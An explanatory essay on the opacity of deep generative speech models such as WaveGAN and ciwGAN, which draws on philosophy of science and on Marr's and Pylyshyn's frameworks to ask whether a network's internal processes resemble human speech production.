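# The black-box problem in deep generative models of speech, and whether their internal states match human processing

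## Speech-generating networks and the human processes they are compared with

A generative model of speech is a neural network that produces speech sound, either from random numbers or from text. The best ones now sound human. Anyone with a network's files can read every number in it, but reading them is not enough to show how the network produces a word, or whether people produce it in a similar way. Researchers call this the black-box problem.

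In *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, Šegedin and Beguš (2025) study a small case of the black-box problem. Their network takes 100 numbers as input and returns about one second of sound. When one particular number equals 1 and eight others equal 0, the sound is the English word "suit": a hiss, a vowel and a t. A person who says "suit" finds the word in memory, puts its sounds in order and moves the tongue and lips to make them. The network has no tongue or lips, and its designers gave it no dictionary or list of sounds. The question is whether anything inside it still resembles what the speaker does. Šegedin and Beguš note that a model can behave in human-like ways while the relation of its internal states and processes to human behaviour remains unclear.

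### From 100 numbers to a waveform

The network derives from WaveGAN, which *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) introduced by adapting an image generator to raw audio. WaveGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train together. The generator produces sounds, and the discriminator scores both generated sounds and real recordings for how real they are.

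Generation starts with 100 random numbers between −1 and 1, the latent variables. They mean nothing before training. The first layer of the generator, the fully connected layer, has a separate set of 16,384 weights for each variable. It multiplies each set by the variable's value and adds everything up:

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{100} z_i W_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a latent variable, $W_i$ is its set of weights, and $b$ is a set of constants. The output $h$ is a grid of 16 time steps by 1,024 channels, where each channel holds one value per time step. Each $W_i$ has the same shape as $h$. As Šegedin and Beguš point out, no other layer has weights that belong to a single variable. Everything a variable contributes to the sound must therefore pass through its own $W_i$.

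Five convolutional upsampling layers then turn the grid into a waveform. Each layer applies the same small filters at every point in time and quadruples the number of time steps. The table uses the dimensions that Donahue and colleagues list, and its durations assume audio at 16,000 samples per second.

| Stage of the generator | Time steps | Channels | Duration of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 16 | 1,024 | 64 ms |
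| First upsampling layer | 64 | 512 | 16 ms |
| Second | 256 | 256 | 4 ms |
| Third | 1,024 | 128 | 1 ms |
| Fourth | 4,096 | 64 | 0.25 ms |
| Fifth (the waveform) | 16,384 | 1 | 0.0625 ms |

The first grid contains as many values as the finished waveform, but it is coarse in time and has many channels, while the waveform is a single series of air-pressure values. Between layers, a simple function sets negative values to zero, although Šegedin and Beguš's version omits this step after the fully connected layer. A last function keeps the waveform's values between −1 and 1.

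Two features of this design matter for any comparison with people. The filters are 25 steps long, so one column of the first grid feeds 25 of the 64 steps in the next layer, or about 400 ms of sound. Neighbouring columns therefore overlap heavily, and none represents only its own 64 ms. The generator also produces the whole second of sound at once, so it does not finish the s of "suit" before starting the vowel.

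### How the discriminator's feedback trains the generator

The discriminator has the same design in reverse. Five convolutional layers reduce 16,384 samples to a grid of 16 by 1,024, and a final layer reduces the grid to one score. Training uses this quantity:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

The first term is the discriminator's average score for real recordings $x$, and the second is its average score for generated sounds $G(z)$. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$, which widens the gap between the two averages, and adjusts the generator's weights to lower $V$. Only the second term depends on the generator, so in practice the generator's loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$, and minimizing it raises the scores of generated sounds.

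At its largest possible value the gap equals the Wasserstein distance, roughly a measure of how far one would have to move the generated sounds, taken as a whole, to make them match the real ones. This holds only if the score cannot change faster than the sound does. Without that limit the discriminator could widen the gap simply by multiplying all its scores. Training enforces the limit with a penalty on the discriminator,

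$$10 \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a point between a real and a generated sound, and the expression inside the brackets measures how far the steepness of the score departs from 1.

The feedback is a set of derivatives. For each generated sound, the training program computes how the score would change if each sample were slightly higher or lower, and traces this back through the layers to every weight in the generator. The generator never receives a recording, so it cannot copy its training data directly and learns about English only through the discriminator's scores.

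Upsampling leaves a faint pitched noise in the generator's output, always at the same phase, and the discriminator could reject generated sounds on that cue alone. To prevent this, Donahue and colleagues shift the activity in the discriminator's layers by a few random steps during training.

After training on 5.3 hours of spoken digits, WaveGAN produced intelligible but rough speech. Human annotators' labels for these sounds matched an automatic classifier's 58% of the time, compared with 95% for real recordings and the 10% expected from guessing. The same design produced speech-like babble when trained on a corpus with a large vocabulary. A convincing "suit" from a network of this kind therefore depends on a very restricted task.

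### The code and the Q-network in ciwGAN

WaveGAN's objective doesn't require any single latent variable to represent anything in particular, so the generator may spread the choice of word over all 100 in a way that no one can disentangle. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) had already addressed this problem for images in *InfoGAN* by also training the generator so that another network can recover part of the generator's input from its output. Beguš (2020) combined the two designs in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*.

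In ciwGAN, some of the latent variables form a one-hot code, a row of numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Šegedin and Beguš's network has nine code variables and 91 random ones. They trained it on 5,803 recordings of nine words, cut from TIMIT, a corpus of sentences read by 630 speakers of American English. Because the code is one-hot, the sum in the fully connected layer includes exactly one of the nine code grids. Selecting "suit", for example, adds the "suit" grid to the constants and the contributions of the random variables.

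The third network, the Q-network, receives only generated sounds and outputs a probability for each code. Its loss is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = -\mathbb{E}_{c,z}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big]$$

This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the Q-network assigns to the code that produced the sound. If the nine codes are equally frequent, a Q-network that gets no information about the code from the sound has a loss of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and one that always assigns probability 1 to the right code has a loss of 0. (The 2025 paper has a formula from reinforcement learning here, evidently by mistake, since its text describes recovering the code.) Training lowers $\mathcal{L}_Q$ by changing the weights of both the Q-network and the generator, so the generator learns to produce sounds from which the Q-network can recover the code.

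Chen and colleagues show why this loss measures information. Let $H(c)$ be the uncertainty about the code before anyone hears the sound, and $I(c;G(z,c))$ the amount by which the sound reduces it. Then

$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c,z}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;G(z,c))$$

Since $H(c)$ is fixed, a lower $\mathcal{L}_Q$ means a higher $L_I$, and therefore a higher guaranteed minimum of information about the code in the sound. The complete objective of ciwGAN is

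$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q)$$

with the gradient penalty on the discriminator as before and $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second demand. In each round the program updates the discriminator five times, then the generator on the discriminator's feedback, then the generator and the Q-network together.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this extra demand by training an ordinary GAN on handwritten digits with a Q-network that gave the generator no feedback. The generated images contained little information about the code. When the Q-network did give feedback, that information quickly rose to its maximum.

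These formulas contain no term for words, so the generator's codes could have become tied to some other acoustic property. Beguš tested this on a network with five codes, trained on five words. He generated 100 sounds per code, setting the active number to 2 instead of 1 to bring out its effect. A trained phonetician who did not know the details of the experiment transcribed the sounds. One code produced "rag" 98 times. Another produced "suit" 72 times and mostly "year" otherwise. The code he assigned to "oily" produced "oily" only 26 times and "water" 61 times.

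The codes correspond to words, though unevenly. The experimenter had already cut the recordings into single words and matched the number of codes to the number of words, so the network learned which recordings belong together, but not that speech is made up of words. A related design, fiwGAN, uses a binary code instead of a one-hot code, so three binary digits can distinguish eight words.

### Current text-to-speech systems

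Commercial speech generators start from text and are far larger. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba with up to 1.5 billion parameters and a million hours of training audio. It has a two-stage design, which the paper calls a mainstream choice in industry. A language model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, takes the text as input and produces 25 speech tokens for each second of speech. Each token is an entry from a fixed list of sound codes. A second network turns the tokens into a spectrogram (the energy at each frequency over time) by flow matching, a method that transforms random noise into the desired output in small steps. A third network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

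Designs vary in what the tokens contain. *One-Step Token-to-Waveform Generation with MeanFlow in Latent Space* (2026) distinguishes acoustic tokens, which keep fine detail of the signal, from semantic tokens, which are more compact and closer to the linguistic content. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) uses both. Its language model emits one semantic token for every 80 ms of speech, a smaller network adds 36 acoustic tokens, and a decoder produces the sound. The decoder's training still uses discriminators. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) replaces the fixed list of tokens with continuous values, which a small network generates with guidance from the language model.

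A text-to-speech language model receives the words as text. In CosyVoice 3, the speech tokens also get some of their content from human transcripts, because they come from a network trained to recognise speech, among other tasks. A ciwGAN receives neither text nor transcripts, so it is better suited to studying what a network can learn from sound alone. But studying a ciwGAN reveals little about what happens inside a large language model that speaks, which researchers have begun to examine by other means. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies sparse autoencoders to CosyVoice 3.

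### Phonemes, allophones and voice onset time

On the human side, the basic unit of comparison is the phoneme, a category of sound that distinguishes words. "Suit" has three phonemes, /s/, /u/ and /t/. A phoneme can vary in sound, and linguists call its variants allophones. For example, the /p/ in "pit" is followed by a puff of air, called aspiration, and this aspirated sound is written [pʰ]. The /p/ in "spit" has no such puff because it follows an /s/. The difference never distinguishes one English word from another, and native speakers rarely notice it, but they produce it reliably.

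Phoneticians measure aspiration by voice onset time, the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of vocal-fold vibration in the vowel. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) reports that at the beginning of words in the TIMIT corpus, this delay averages 49.6 ms for p, 55.2 ms for t and 67.5 ms for k without a preceding s, and 19.4, 25.6 and 30.1 ms respectively with one. Individual values in the two contexts overlap considerably, partly because the sample includes unstressed syllables, where English speakers aspirate less.

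The pattern suits tests of neural networks because a network has to link the s to the release of the p across a short silence, while the lips are closed. Beguš trained a WaveGAN on such sequences to see whether it would learn the link. The two kinds of p differ by about 30 ms on average, less than half of one time step in the generator's first grid. At that layer, the difference can hardly appear as a shift from one column to the next, and is more likely to appear in the pattern of activity across channels.

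### Speaking and hearing

Psycholinguists usually divide the production of a word into three stages: choosing a word that fits the intended meaning, assembling its sounds in order, and articulating them. In everyday speech, the second stage can fail after the first has succeeded. A person with a word on the tip of the tongue has chosen it but cannot retrieve its sounds, and someone who says "par cark" for "car park" has the right sounds in the wrong places. During articulation, the brain's motor areas direct the breath, larynx, tongue and lips, whose movements overlap. For example, many speakers round their lips for the vowel of "suit" while still producing the s.

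Beguš likens the generator to the part of speech production that comes before articulation, and the discriminator to imitation, the pressure on a learner to sound like other speakers. The parallel is loose because children hear the speech they imitate, whereas the generator receives only the discriminator's scores. The generator also has no articulators, so a single network must both plan the speech and produce the sound that humans make with the vocal tract.

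Hearing begins when sound moves the eardrum and the small bones behind it, which carry the vibration to the cochlea in the inner ear. Different places along the cochlea respond best to different frequencies, and hair cells there convert the movement into nerve signals. The auditory nerve carries these signals to the brainstem, where neurons follow the timing of a sound so closely that electrodes on the scalp can record a response resembling its waveform. The signals then travel through the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex, in a fold of the temporal lobe called Heschl's gyrus. Nearby areas, the superior temporal gyrus and sulcus, respond more selectively to speech, and the inferior frontal gyrus takes part in language more broadly. Signals also run back down from the cortex, so the brainstem's response depends partly on experience.

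### Networks that take in speech

Much of the evidence about speech in the brain comes from people listening. A generator that starts from random numbers receives no sound, and in a ciwGAN only the discriminator and the Q-network do. Networks that generate no speech are therefore a large part of the debate.

The networks wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are self-supervised, meaning they learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting parts hidden during training. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses convolutional layers to summarise the waveform every 20 ms and hides about half of these steps. A transformer, a network in which each step can draw on all the others, then has to pick the correct sound unit for each hidden step from a set that includes 100 wrong ones from the same recording. The network develops its list of units during training. After pre-training on some 53,000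 hours of audio and further training on ten minutes of transcribed speech, one version got 4.8% of words wrong on clean recordings.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) simplified the task. A standard algorithm first sorts short frames of sound into 100 clusters by acoustic similarity, and the network learns to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. Training then repeats with 500 new clusters, formed from the network's internal activity, as the targets.

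Whisper, which OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), is a speech recogniser that converts sound into text. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), it learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts of uneven accuracy. Some speech generators also use Whisper. During the training of *Voxtral TTS*, the semantic tokens come to match Whisper's internal activity, so a study of a recogniser can be relevant to how a current system generates speech.

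Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, explain why self-supervised networks are more plausible models to compare with people. Earlier work had matched brain activity with networks that needed enormous amounts of data, labels that no child receives, text instead of sound, or an implausibly large memory. Millet and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours of unlabelled speech, which they consider roughly comparable to what infants hear during early language acquisition, and compared the network with brain scans of 412 people listening to audiobooks. The network is still partly implausible because, when its transformer fills in a hidden stretch of speech, it also uses the sound that comes afterwards, which a listener has not yet heard.

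## What it means for a speech network to be opaque

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the definition of opacity that most later discussions start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps or parts that matter for explaining or justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, in which a computer performs far more calculations than anyone could check. Under this definition, an unchanged network can stop being opaque to someone who works out what its parts do.

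### Three things people call a black box

Some systems are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. A company that sells synthetic voices may withhold its network's weights, so that outsiders can study only the sounds. Publishing the weights would solve this problem. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside both secrecy and the difficulty that untrained readers have with code, and concentrates on the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Secrecy also matters little in research on small speech networks. Beguš, for example, trained his network with code that Donahue and colleagues had released.

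Other computations are open to inspection but too long to follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), as Beisbart (2021) explains in *Opacity thought through*, call a process opaque when a person cannot survey all the steps that justify its result. The idea comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, which no one could do by hand in a reasonable time. A ciwGAN's computation is also too long to survey. Given the size of its layers, it takes roughly 850 million multiplications to produce one second of sound. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 270 years without a break.

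A third kind of opacity would remain even if someone had the 270 years. Humphreys quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results on a huge amount of tape. Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone reading the tape would have all the facts about the molecules but no description of the water in useful terms.

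Beisbart makes a similar point with an imaginary scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She may still be unable to tell which earlier steps explain a later one, or what would have happened if one value had been different. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. In a later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) concludes that opacity in Humphreys's sense is only part of what troubles researchers, who also lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

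The black-box problem for speech networks is mainly that nobody can explain, in terms people understand, how a network produces its output, even when all its internal values can be read. For a phonologist, those terms might be vowels and consonants, or smaller or larger units that linguists have not yet named.

### Working out the first layer by hand

The first layer of a ciwGAN shows the difference between following a computation and understanding it. With the code for "suit" switched on and the other eight codes at zero, its weighted sum gives the entry in column $t$ and channel $k$ as

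$$h_{t,k} = b_{t,k} + W^{\text{suit}}_{t,k} + \sum_{i=1}^{91} z_i W_{i,t,k}$$

where $b$ stands for the constants and $W$ for the weights, and the sum covers the 91 random variables. Anyone with a calculator can do these 91 multiplications and 92 additions, and at ten seconds per multiplication a single entry takes about a quarter of an hour. The whole grid of 16,384 entries would take just under six months without a break, which is tedious but possible.

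Suppose, using invented values, that in column 4, channel 200, the constant is 0.02, the weight for "suit" is 0.31, and the random variables together contribute −0.05. The entry is then 0.28. This calculation is complete and correct, but it doesn't show whether 0.28 has anything to do with the vowel in "suit". The designers assigned no meaning to channel 200. Column 4 corresponds to a time around a fifth of a second into the sound, but columns overlap so much that this one affects parts of both the s and the vowel.

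To compute the next layer, the network multiplies this entry of the first grid by 12,800 different weights, one for each combination of 25 time steps and 512 channels. Each value in the new layer is the sum of contributions from about 6,400 entries of the first grid. The network then sets negative sums to zero. Suppose the entry adds 0.02 to one of these sums. If the other contributions add up to −0.05, the result is zero with or without the entry. If they add up to 0.01, the entry triples the result. Its effect on the sound therefore depends on the rest of the grid, including the random variables, so no one can make a fixed list of entries and their effects.

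This example also shows a weakness that Beisbart finds in Humphreys's definition, which does not specify what counts as a relevant element. The generator has only six layers, so if the elements are whole layers, a researcher can easily know what each one computes, and the network is hardly opaque. If they are single multiplications, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that any one is relevant. A linguist probably needs elements of intermediate size, namely patterns across many entries that have a similar effect in different words. Šegedin and Beguš looked for such patterns in the first layer and found some for vowels.

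### Kinds of transparency, and who needs them

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A researcher can have any one of these without the others.

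Creel notes that a machine-learning system also involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. In a ciwGAN, the training algorithm is functionally transparent, since a few formulas define what each of the three networks is optimized for and how the program updates it. The resulting algorithm is not functionally transparent, because nobody wrote the rules by which the trained generator turns a code into "suit". Creel describes the same situation in image recognition, where a researcher could trace thousands of artificial neurons and correctly predict how the network will classify a picture, yet still not know how much each neuron contributed or why the network succeeded.

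Run transparency can reveal that a network's behaviour comes from an accident of its training data. Creel's example is Google's DeepDream, a tool that visualises what an image network has learned to detect. Its images of dumbbells had arms attached, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting dumbbells. Similarly, in Šegedin and Beguš's ciwGAN, a speech network, the weights are largest in the early columns because the words happened to occupy the first half of each training recording, and someone unaware of this might look for a linguistic reason.

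An explanation can also satisfy people without describing the process. Creel discusses LIME, a method that approximates a complicated classifier with a simple one near a single case. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing and headache as the symptoms that led to the result. Doctors find such a list useful, and Creel counts it as a gain in functional transparency, but the original system never produces one. Similarly, a researcher could summarise a speech network's output with simple rules about phonemes that correspond to nothing inside the network. Such a summary would be poor evidence that the network works as people do.

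Which kind of explanation is useful depends on who wants it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that different people need to know different elements of the same system, and that a network's weights are often the wrong ones. He illustrates this with a bank's system for assessing loans, which tellers, programmers, applicants and regulators all have reasons to understand. The same holds for a speech generator:

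- Someone who operates it needs to know what text it accepts and what it returns.
- An engineer trying to remove a metallic noise needs to find the part of the network where the noise arises.
- A person whose recordings were in the training data may want to know whether the network can reproduce their voice.
- A phonologist wants to know how the network gets from a code to an s, a vowel and a t.

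Zednik groups requests to explain a system into questions about what it does, why, how, and where in the system it happens. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds that an account of interpretability should specify both which part of the system is being explained and which part is used to explain it. Earlier research on ciwGAN mostly used latent variables to explain sounds, while Šegedin and Beguš used the latent variables' weights to explain the variables themselves. Progress on one of these tasks may not help with the other, so calling a network "interpretable" means little unless we say which task we mean.

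### Opacity and correspondence are independent

Opacity concerns a process and a person trying to explain it. Correspondence concerns two processes, one in a network and one in a human speaker or listener. All four combinations are possible:

| | Human-like | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | Guenther's models of speech production, if they are correct | A rule-based formant synthesiser |
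| **Opaque** | Another person | WaveGAN, in the timing of its steps |

A rule-based formant synthesiser, an older type of speech generator, stores each vowel as a few resonant frequencies called formants. For the vowel of "suit" in a man's voice, these lie near 300 and 900 Hz. The program filters a buzz or a hiss to produce these resonances and follows hand-written rules to move from one sound to the next. The synthesiser is transparent, because its programmer can explain every detail of the output. But it is not a model of a speaker, because its rules are designed to reproduce measurements of sound waves, and it neither learns to speak nor plans tongue movements.

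The neuroscientist Frank Guenther has built transparent models that are intended to resemble human processing. As Beguš describes them, they consist of simple neural maps based on what brain imaging shows about neurons involved in speech production. The builders assigned each map its role, so they know what it does. Experiments are needed to test whether the brain works the same way. The models also depend on some abstraction in their input and do not cover allophones such as the two kinds of English p.

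Other people's minds show that a process can be both human-like and opaque. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and that people's self-knowledge has similar gaps. For example, two native English speakers both aspirate the p in "pit", presumably by much the same process, but neither can describe that process.

WaveGAN is opaque because nobody knows the rules it has learned. Researchers do know that, unlike a speaker, it generates the whole one-second sound at once. It may still resemble people at another level of description, such as the units it uses.

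Explaining a network therefore does not establish that it works like a person. A fully understood ciwGAN might have no more in common with a speaker than the formant synthesiser has. Equally, a network that worked exactly as the brain does would still be opaque if nobody understood how either worked. Opacity does, however, make such a similarity harder to detect, and Zednik lists the difficulty of comparing artificial networks with brains among its consequences.

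### Whether opacity matters

Some linguists argue against using neural networks in phonology because researchers cannot uncover what the networks represent. Beguš cites Rawski and Heinz (2019) among those who have raised this objection. The objection is serious because phonologists want to explain how speakers get from stored words to sounds, and a network that produces the right sounds by unknown means does not explain this.

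Beguš replies that researchers can at least partially uncover the representations. He looked for statistical links between latent variables and features of the generated speech, then changed the variables to see whether the features changed too. He thus accepts that opacity would be a defect and disputes only that it is permanent. Rejecting networks for good would require opacity that no one could ever remove. Humphreys distinguishes opacity from essential opacity, but Zednik points out that even essential opacity, as Humphreys understands it, depends on practical limits such as time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce it.

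Finding that a latent variable controls the presence of an s links the generator's input to its output, but does not show what the layers between them do. Šegedin and Beguš acknowledge that a network may produce good speech while storing its knowledge in unsystematic or indecipherable ways, which is why they examined the first layer directly.

Beguš observes that most computational models of phonology manipulate ready-made units such as phonemes. Their steps are easier to state than a deep network's because the modeller has supplied the categories, but a child has to discover those categories in continuous sound. A network trained on raw recordings faces the same problem, so researchers who reject it for its opacity lose a way of studying how a learner might solve it.

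Durán and Formanek question the demand for transparency, arguing that people can be justified in trusting a computation they cannot survey if the method is reliable. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends this position, called computational reliabilism, from simulations to machine learning. Evidence for reliability comes from technical tests, the expert and scientific knowledge built into a system, and other scientists' scrutiny of its results. Durán compares this with trust in a microscope, which rests on the optics behind its design, the skill of its user and a community able to judge what the user reports.

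On this view, high accuracy alone does not justify believing a network's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal, because the network had no connection to what researchers know about crime. Grote, Genin and Sullivan add in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that are accurate under training conditions can fail unexpectedly in use.

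Reliability is still what matters for many uses of synthetic speech. A railway company needs its announcements to contain the right words, clearly spoken. It can check this by testing the system thoroughly, including on unusual station names, without knowing how the network represents a vowel.

This defence is much less useful to someone who wants to explain human speech. Durán asks when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output, such as a diagnosis or a prediction, but a ciwGAN outputs a sound, which is neither true nor false. The network's reliability can support the claim that it usually produces an acceptable "suit", and perhaps predictions about how speakers will pronounce new words, but not claims about how speakers produce those words. Creel notes that on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, an explanation must identify the parts of a system and how they affect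 one another, so inputs and outputs alone are not enough.

An opaque network can help researchers determine whether a pattern in human speech can be learned from recordings. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that what people can learn about a phenomenon from a model depends on outside evidence connecting the two. For claims about what is learnable, that connection is fairly direct. If a network with no built-in phonology learns from recordings alone to shorten the aspiration of p after s, then the recordings contain enough information for at least one kind of learner to acquire the pattern. Researchers can establish this from the network's design, training data and output, without knowing how it works inside. Šegedin and Beguš also mention a stronger inference, that the network is a plausible model of how people acquire phonology.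 That inference needs evidence that children learn the pattern in a similar way, which reliable output does not provide.

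## What it would mean for a network to process speech as humans do

The claim that a network processes speech as humans do can mean several things. The weakest version is that the network produces the same sounds as a person. A stronger version adds that it makes the same errors and learns in the same order. Other versions are that the network internally holds the same information as a speaker, organises it in the same way, or goes through the same steps. The strongest version is that its physical parts work as the brain's do.

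### Marr's three levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. His example is a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child adding columns of digits may follow the same algorithm as the register, using neurons instead of transistors.

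A representation makes some information easy to use and other information hard to recover. Marr points out that 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary are the same number, but powers of 10 are easy to recognise in decimal and powers of 2 are easy to recognise in binary. Two systems can therefore hold the same information but organise it differently.

At the computational level, a ciwGAN resembles a speaker in that both turn the choice of a word into a sound from which a listener can recover the word. The generator does this because its training favours sounds that the Q-network can identify. But a speaker also chooses words for their meaning, and the network has no meanings to express.

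The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in 1984, between weak and strong equivalence. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) explains that two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the basic operations from which a system builds everything else it does. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn gives the example of arithmetic. A computer works in binary, using different operations from the ones people learn at school, so it can give all the right answers without being a model of how people calculate.

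Two systems can be strongly equivalent without being made of the same material. Pylyshyn counts the size of a calculator's storage registers as part of its architecture, and physically different calculators can have registers of the same size. Saying that a network works physically like a brain therefore claims more than strong equivalence.

| Claim about the network | Marr's level | Relation to Pylyshyn's distinction | Evidence that would bear on it |
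|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Computational | Weak equivalence | Listening tests, acoustic measurements |
| Same errors and order of learning | Behaviour that gives clues to the algorithm | Indirect evidence for strong equivalence | Slips of the tongue, comparison with children at several stages |
| Same information inside | Algorithmic (representation) | Part of strong equivalence | Reading properties of speech from network and brain activity |
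| Same organisation of it | Algorithmic (representation) | Part of strong equivalence | Whether a change to one sound carries over to other words |
| Same steps | Algorithmic (procedure) | Strong equivalence, if the basic operations also match | Timing, intermediate states |
| Same physical implementation | Implementation | Stronger than strong equivalence | Anatomy and physiology |

Neural networks fit this scheme imperfectly because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, they do not clearly separate algorithm from implementation. In a ciwGAN, a convolutional filter is part of the algorithm, since it is a step in a computation that many kinds of chip could perform. But a researcher who compares filters with groups of neurons is treating the filters as the implementation. Anyone who claims a match at the implementation level has to specify whether it concerns the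 filters or the chip.

### Evidence about internal processes

Matching outputs can establish only weak equivalence. To go further, psychologists look for side effects of processing, such as how long a task takes and what errors people make. Dawson describes a classic experiment by Saul Sternberg, in which people memorised a short list and then decided whether a given item was on it. Each extra item on the list added the same amount of time to a yes as to a no. If people stopped searching when they found the item, it would have added only half as much to a yes, because they would have checked half the list on average. Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list every time. Yet *Cognitive Architectures*, a later chapter of Dawson's book, uses the same experiment to show that researchers can infer different processes from the same results.

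Timing is of little use for comparing which words are difficult for a ciwGAN and for people. People usually take longer to start saying a rare word than a common one, but a ciwGAN performs the same number of multiplications for every word. A text-to-speech language model does take longer to produce a longer word, but only because it generates a fixed number of tokens for each second of speech. Researchers can compare difficulty in other ways, such as checking whether a network and people are least accurate on the same items.

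Errors can reveal the form in which a system holds information. People who read a list of words and then recall it tend to confuse words that sound alike, which suggests that they hold the words in memory as sounds. Errors can also rule out an algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes because it did not fit experiments on human vision, but they kept their account of what the brain computes. In speech, a slip such as "par cark" for "car park" suggests that the speaker handles the first sound of a word separately from the rest. A generator that stored each word whole would produce such a slip only by accident.

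The order in which a network learns sounds is a similar clue. Many children learning English at first leave out the "s" in "spit". A network that also left it out early in training would match them at that stage, but perhaps for a different reason, such as a discriminator that detects faults in vowels before faults in hissing sounds.

More direct evidence would come from intermediate states. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn discusses experiments in which people solve problems while thinking aloud. The method works only for slow, deliberate tasks, and people leave out steps or invent them afterwards. Nobody can describe how they assemble the word "suit" as they say it, although having a word on the tip of the tongue partly reveals one intermediate state. In a network, researchers first have to establish which intermediate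 values, if any, play a similar role. Pylyshyn adds that failing to find intermediate states does not prove that a step has none.

A shared pattern may also come from the material a system handles and reveal little about its mechanism. Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after one particular signal. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French, the pattern would vanish without any change to the wiring. Similarly, a generator that shortens the aspiration of p after s has probably learned this from English recordings. Researchers could check by training the same design on French, where p has little aspiration in any position. If the pattern disappeared, the network and English speakers would both follow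 a pattern of English without necessarily processing it the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether behavioural evidence can ever identify an algorithm. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports cannot help anyone choose between competing computational models unless the states in those models correlate with types of brain state. On that view, psychologists have to study the brain at the same time. Pylyshyn is more optimistic about behavioural evidence, but he too offers no set of conditions that would guarantee strong equivalence.

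### Two generators with identical recordings

Suppose two generators each produce the nine words on which Šegedin and Beguš trained their ciwGAN. One, the assembler, stores each vowel and consonant once, along with instructions for building each word and joining its sounds smoothly. It uses the same stored vowel for "back" and "ask". The other, the template generator, stores nine recordings of the assembler's output, one for each whole word. Given the same code, the two generators produce identical waveforms.

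The two generators are weakly equivalent, so no listening test on the nine words can distinguish them. They also share much of their information, because the templates contain the vowel of "back" and the vowel of "ask" as sound. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity, could probably identify the vowel in either generator. But the assembler stores that vowel once, while the template generator stores it twice, in unrelated recordings. Their steps also differ, since the assembler joins sounds and the template generator retrieves a finished word. If both run on the same kind of computer, they match at the computational and hardware levels but differ at the level in between. A match on one claim in the table therefore does not guarantee a match on every claim below it.

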